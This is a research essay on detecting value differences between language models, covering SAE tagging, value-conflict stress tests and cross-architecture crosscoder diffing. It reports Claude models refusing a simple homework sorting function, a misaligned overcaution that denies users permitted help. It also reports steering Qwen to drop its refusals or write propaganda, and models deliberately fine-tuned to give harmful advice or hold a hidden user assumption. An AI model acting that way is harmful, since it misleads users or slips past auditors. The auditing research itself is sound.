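SAE comparisons of answers have confirmed very few differences in values, meaning what a model treats as good, important or off limits. Almost all the verified differences are in form or manner, such as tables, eager openings and offers of further help. The clearest exception is the Qwen model that gave harmful advice after researchers deliberately trained it on bad financial advice. Grok-4's disclaimers might reflect a concern for honesty, but they might equally be a habit of wording.

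Leading models differ in values, sometimes sharply, when a prompt forces them to choose. The usual comparisons don't show this, partly because of their prompts and partly because of how the tags work.

### Why ordinary chat reveals so few values

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025), a study from Anthropic, measured how often values come up in everyday use of Claude. It started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, and an LLM picked out the 308,210 (44%) that called for judgment more than facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values in each of Claude's responses, counting any consideration about what matters that seemed to have shaped the response. It found 3,307 different values. Human reviewers agreed with its readings 98.8% of the time, though this figure doesn't measure how many values the model missed.

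The most common values were helpfulness, which appeared in 23.4% of the subjective conversations, professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Any company's chatbot would probably show these, so they are of little use for telling models apart.

Claude stated its ethical principles more openly when it resisted what a user wanted, but it resisted strongly in only 3.0% of the subjective conversations and mildly in 2.4%. These make up about 24 in every 1,000 conversations of all kinds. Even if one model resisted in all 24 and another in none, the gap would be 2.4 percentage points, below the SAE method's 3-point cut-off. Visitors to Chatbot Arena may not ask the same things as Claude's users, but such conversations would have to be a good deal more common there to change the result. The fine-tuned Gemma model's assumption about its user's gender went undetected for a similar reason.

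The tags cause the other problem, because a feature fires on particular words, while a value often shows only in the answer as a whole or in what it leaves out. One user asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied a detailed one. The two omissions are the revealing part of that answer, but no token marks them. Similarly, two essays on immigration could contain the same arguments and get the same on-or-off tags, even if one presents the arguments against immigration only to dismiss them.

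Political slant leaves some traces in wording. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) describes SAEs trained on the activations of a single model, in which the features for partisanship resemble recognizable talking points. At one layer, a code with only 64 active features captured most, but not all, of the partisan signal. A reader model's SAE could therefore plausibly tag partisan language in an answer, if the prompts produced any.

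### Prompts that force a choice

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts for this purpose in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from the list of 3,307 values and had three LLMs write requests in which a model must favor one value over the other. They also produced versions in which the user strongly favors one of the two values. In one, the user wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

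Twelve models answered: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. For each value in a pair, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favors it) and placed each model's answer on it. If $r^{(1)}$ and $r^{(2)}$ are the models' scores on the two values, their disagreement is

$$D = \max\left(\text{SD}(r^{(1)}),\ \text{SD}(r^{(2)})\right)$$

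where SD is the standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues called a disagreement high if $D$ was at least 1.5. Scores that span only two points have a standard deviation of about 1 at most, so a value of 1.5 means that at least two models were three or more points apart.

More than 220,000 of the 300,000 scenarios produced a significant disagreement between at least one pair of models. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so each scenario had many chances to produce one. But more than 70,000 scenarios, nearly a quarter, divided most of the models.

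The values that models expressed often differed by company. In scenarios with high disagreement, Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, Gemini and Grok expressed emotional depth and critical thinking, and OpenAI's models expressed efficiency and technical excellence. Other values varied between individual models with no clear pattern by company. For example, some models expressed "business effectiveness" 4.5 times as often as others.

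Zhang and colleagues also looked for outliers, meaning answers at least four points away from those of nine or more other models. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the most, for nearly opposite reasons. Grok 4 tended to go along with requests that other models resisted, such as one for a no-limits comedy routine about suicide. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of three Claude models that declined to write a simple sorting function for a student's homework and offered tutoring instead.

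In the clearest political example, an undecided voter demanded one-sided reasons to vote for a particular presidential candidate. GPT-4.1 recommended Joe Biden and Grok 4 recommended Kamala Harris. Both models took a side when pressed, but one answer from each can't establish a political leaning. Testing for a leaning would require asking the question many times and in many forms.

These results show that models' values differ, but they exaggerate how much the differences matter in everyday use, since the value counts come only from scenarios chosen because the models disagreed. Claude 4 Opus also helped write the scenarios, wrote the scales, placed the answers on them, and listed the values that distinguished each model, including itself. Longer answers could have led to more entries on that list.

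LLM judges don't reliably agree on questions like these. When three of them checked 5,000 answers against OpenAI's published rules for its models, Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5% and o3 with 35.5%. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two judges, was 0.42. For example, o3 accepted the home-school curriculum because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude objected to its omissions. A judge checking SAE hypotheses about values would face the same difficulty, so whether a difference is verified could depend on the choice of judge.

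### One dictionary for two models

Researchers can also look for value-laden differences inside the models. Jiralerspong and Bricken's *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (February 2026) compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Earlier work with crosscoders had compared a model only with its own fine-tuned version.

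To train a crosscoder, they pass the same text through both models and collect activations from a middle layer of each. The models may split the text differently. One might treat "1989" as a single token and the other as "198" and "9", so a program matches the stretches of text and takes the activation at the end of each. The crosscoder then describes both activations with one set of features. Feature $i$ has a single strength, $f_i$, but two dictionary columns, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$, one for rebuilding each model's activation. Leaving out constants,

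$$\hat{x}^A = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A \qquad \hat{x}^B = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B$$

The relative length of the two columns indicates which model uses the feature:

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}$$

A value near 0.5 means that both models use it, and a value near 1 means that only model A does.

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team, explains why an ordinary crosscoder is bad at finding features exclusive to one model. A shared feature reduces the error for two models while taking up one place in the dictionary. If a feature improves reconstruction by $b$ and adds a sparsity penalty of $c$ for each model it represents, a shared feature lowers the training loss by $2(b - c)$ and an exclusive one by only $b - c$. When places are scarce, an exclusive feature has to combine several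 ideas to lower the loss enough to be included. In the team's tests on real models, exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many were hard to interpret.

Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved some features for each model. Of their 131,072 features, 5% can rebuild only model A's activations, 5% only model B's, and the rest both. They trained this version, called a dedicated feature crosscoder, on 100 million matched tokens, half from web pages and half from chatbot conversations. They had Claude Opus 4.1 label the features, then tested the most interesting ones by steering.

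| Model | Feature | When strengthened | When weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Writes propaganda | Answers questions it normally refuses |
| Qwen3-8B | Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese foreign lending (three features) | Volunteers the government's position | No clear effect |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Writes propaganda | Stops censoring its answers |
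| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | American exceptionalism | Asserts American superiority | No clear effect |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal over copyright | Refuses a sandwich recipe | Attempts copyrighted text, mostly inventing it |

The strongest evidence is for the Communist Party feature in Qwen. When asked about June 4, 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square crackdown, Qwen normally says that it can't provide information, but it discusses the date when the feature is weakened. Claude Opus 4.1 rated answers to 30 sensitive questions about China. Strengthening and weakening the feature moved Qwen's ratings in opposite directions, while Llama's hardly changed. The feature also appeared in all five training runs with reserved places. DeepSeek's model has a similar feature, but as its name indicates, it is built on a Qwen3 model, so this isn't an independent finding.

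The Llama feature is weaker evidence of a difference in behavior. Without steering, Llama gave a balanced answer about the United States. The experiment shows that Llama has a direction that produces boasting about America when amplified, but not that Llama boasts more than Qwen in ordinary use. One of the five runs also missed the feature. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that steering in general may affect several features at once or produce the expected behavior by an unintended route.

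The copyright feature is the best example of an unexpected discovery. Earlier research had suggested looking for political features in Chinese models, but Jiralerspong and Bricken didn't know beforehand that the two models differed over copyright. After finding the feature, they could confirm the difference with ordinary requests, such as asking for the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book.

The crosscoder has an advantage over tagging here because it doesn't depend on what the models write. Both models process the same 100 million tokens, which include plenty of political text, and their activations can differ even on topics that neither would bring up with a user.

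Its labels, however, show why values are hard to identify by tagging. Claude described the Communist Party feature only by topic, as "terms and phrases related to Chinese human rights issues, political dissent" and persecution. If a reader model had an identical feature, that feature could fire both on an answer that defends the government and on one that condemns it. Only steering showed which side Qwen's feature pushed the model toward.

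Outsiders can use the method only on models whose weights they can download. For those models, it requires moderate resources. Each comparison took about a day on three high-end Nvidia processors to collect activations, another day on one processor to train the crosscoder, and about 500,000 queries to Claude for the labels.

### Features that only look exclusive

Training a crosscoder can create differences that don't exist. Dumas and colleagues found thousands of features that seemed to belong only to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, but most were hard to interpret. They checked each feature by measuring how much it helped to explain each model's activations:

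$$\nu_i = \frac{\beta_i^{\text{base}}}{\beta_i^{\text{chat}}}$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the multiple of the feature that best fits a model's activations. The ratio should be near 0 for a feature that exists only in the chat version and near 1 for a shared one. Most of the supposedly exclusive features were present in both models.

The usual sparsity penalty was to blame. It charges for the total strength of the features, multiplied by the lengths of their columns. One shared feature of strength $f$ costs

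$$\lambda f\left(\lVert d^A \rVert + \lVert d^B \rVert\right)$$

and two separate copies, one for each model, cost $\lambda f \lVert d^A \rVert + \lambda f \lVert d^B \rVert$, which is the same. The crosscoder therefore has no reason to keep a shared idea together. The penalty can also shrink one of the two columns to zero when an idea is merely less important in that model.

Dumas and colleagues fixed this with BatchTopK, which limits how many features can be active regardless of their strength, so two copies of a feature take two places where one would do. The false features disappeared, and the exclusive ones that remained made sense, including several that represent different reasons to refuse a request.

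The political features come from a crosscoder that already used BatchTopK, so this fault can't explain them. But reserving places creates a similar problem, because training fills them whether or not the models differ. On artificial data with 102 truly exclusive features, the reserved places helped recover more of these features but usually produced more false ones too. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) makes the same criticism, that many features in the reserved places stand for concepts both models represent.

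Claude flagged 351 of Llama's exclusive features and 251 of Qwen's as worth a closer look. Most of the flagged features concerned topics such as violence, sexual content and hacking. Both lists had features for all three, and the two models refused such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the exclusive features they found don't correspond to meaningful differences in behavior. They argue that a safety audit should accept false alarms to miss less, which is reasonable if someone has time to check them.

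Their check of exclusivity is not very strict. They trained a simple map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to carry a feature across, and steered both models with that feature. If an LLM judge found the effects completely different, the feature got the top score of 5. All the political features in the table scored 5, but so did features for hiking trails, leap years and the web-programming tool Django, which both models can surely write about. In one example, the feature made Llama describe a floating island resort, while Qwen repeated "the user is the user". It looks more like the map failed to carry the feature across than like Qwen lacks the idea.

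The claim that a feature is exclusive to one model is therefore only about how that model represents an idea. Llama may contain as much information about the Communist Party's views as Qwen does. For someone choosing between the two models, the refusals about Tiananmen Square matter more than whether a feature is exclusive.

### How to test whether tagging helps with values

No published study appears to have tried SAE tagging on value-conflict prompts alongside an LLM-only method and human raters. Kempf and colleagues suggest choosing prompts to bring out a behavior of interest, but all their comparisons used general chat.

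Someone could run such a test with existing materials by drawing 2,000 of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios at random, without favoring those on which the models disagreed, and collecting answers from two models. Half of the scenarios would be used to find differences and the other half to check them. The reader model should receive each prompt along with the answer. The SAE method and the improved LLM-only method should produce the same number of hypotheses, in the same style.

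People would then read pairs of whole answers, with the models' names hidden, and say which answer shows the stated value more. The raters should hold a range of political views, because what looks neutral to one person may look partisan to another. If 200 pairs get a clear verdict, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a hypothesis that picks the right model 60% of the time would be distinguishable from chance. The main result to report is the number of confirmed differences that only the SAE method had found. If there are none, the only possible advantage of tagging for comparing values is a lower cost.

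The result would be easier to interpret alongside a comparison of a model with itself, as Google DeepMind did with its agents. It would also help to compare a model with a copy instructed to favor, say, personal liberty over public safety, because the difference between them would be known in advance.

The test should also include mirrored prompts, such as a request to argue for one party and the same request for the other. Suppose model A refuses 30% of the requests on behalf of the left and 10% of those on behalf of the right, while model B refuses 20% of both. Overall, both models refuse 20% of the time, and an ordinary comparison finds no gap at all. The bias appears only when the feature frequencies $f$ for the two sides are subtracted within each model first:

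$$\left(f_A^{\text{left}} - f_A^{\text{right}}\right) - \left(f_B^{\text{left}} - f_B^{\text{right}}\right) = 20 - 0 = 20 \text{ points}$$

An LLM that reads one prompt at a time can't detect this pattern, because no single answer contains it. SAE tags might be most likely to help here, because a program can do the same subtraction for all 65,536 features without anyone having to guess in advance which ones will reveal a bias.
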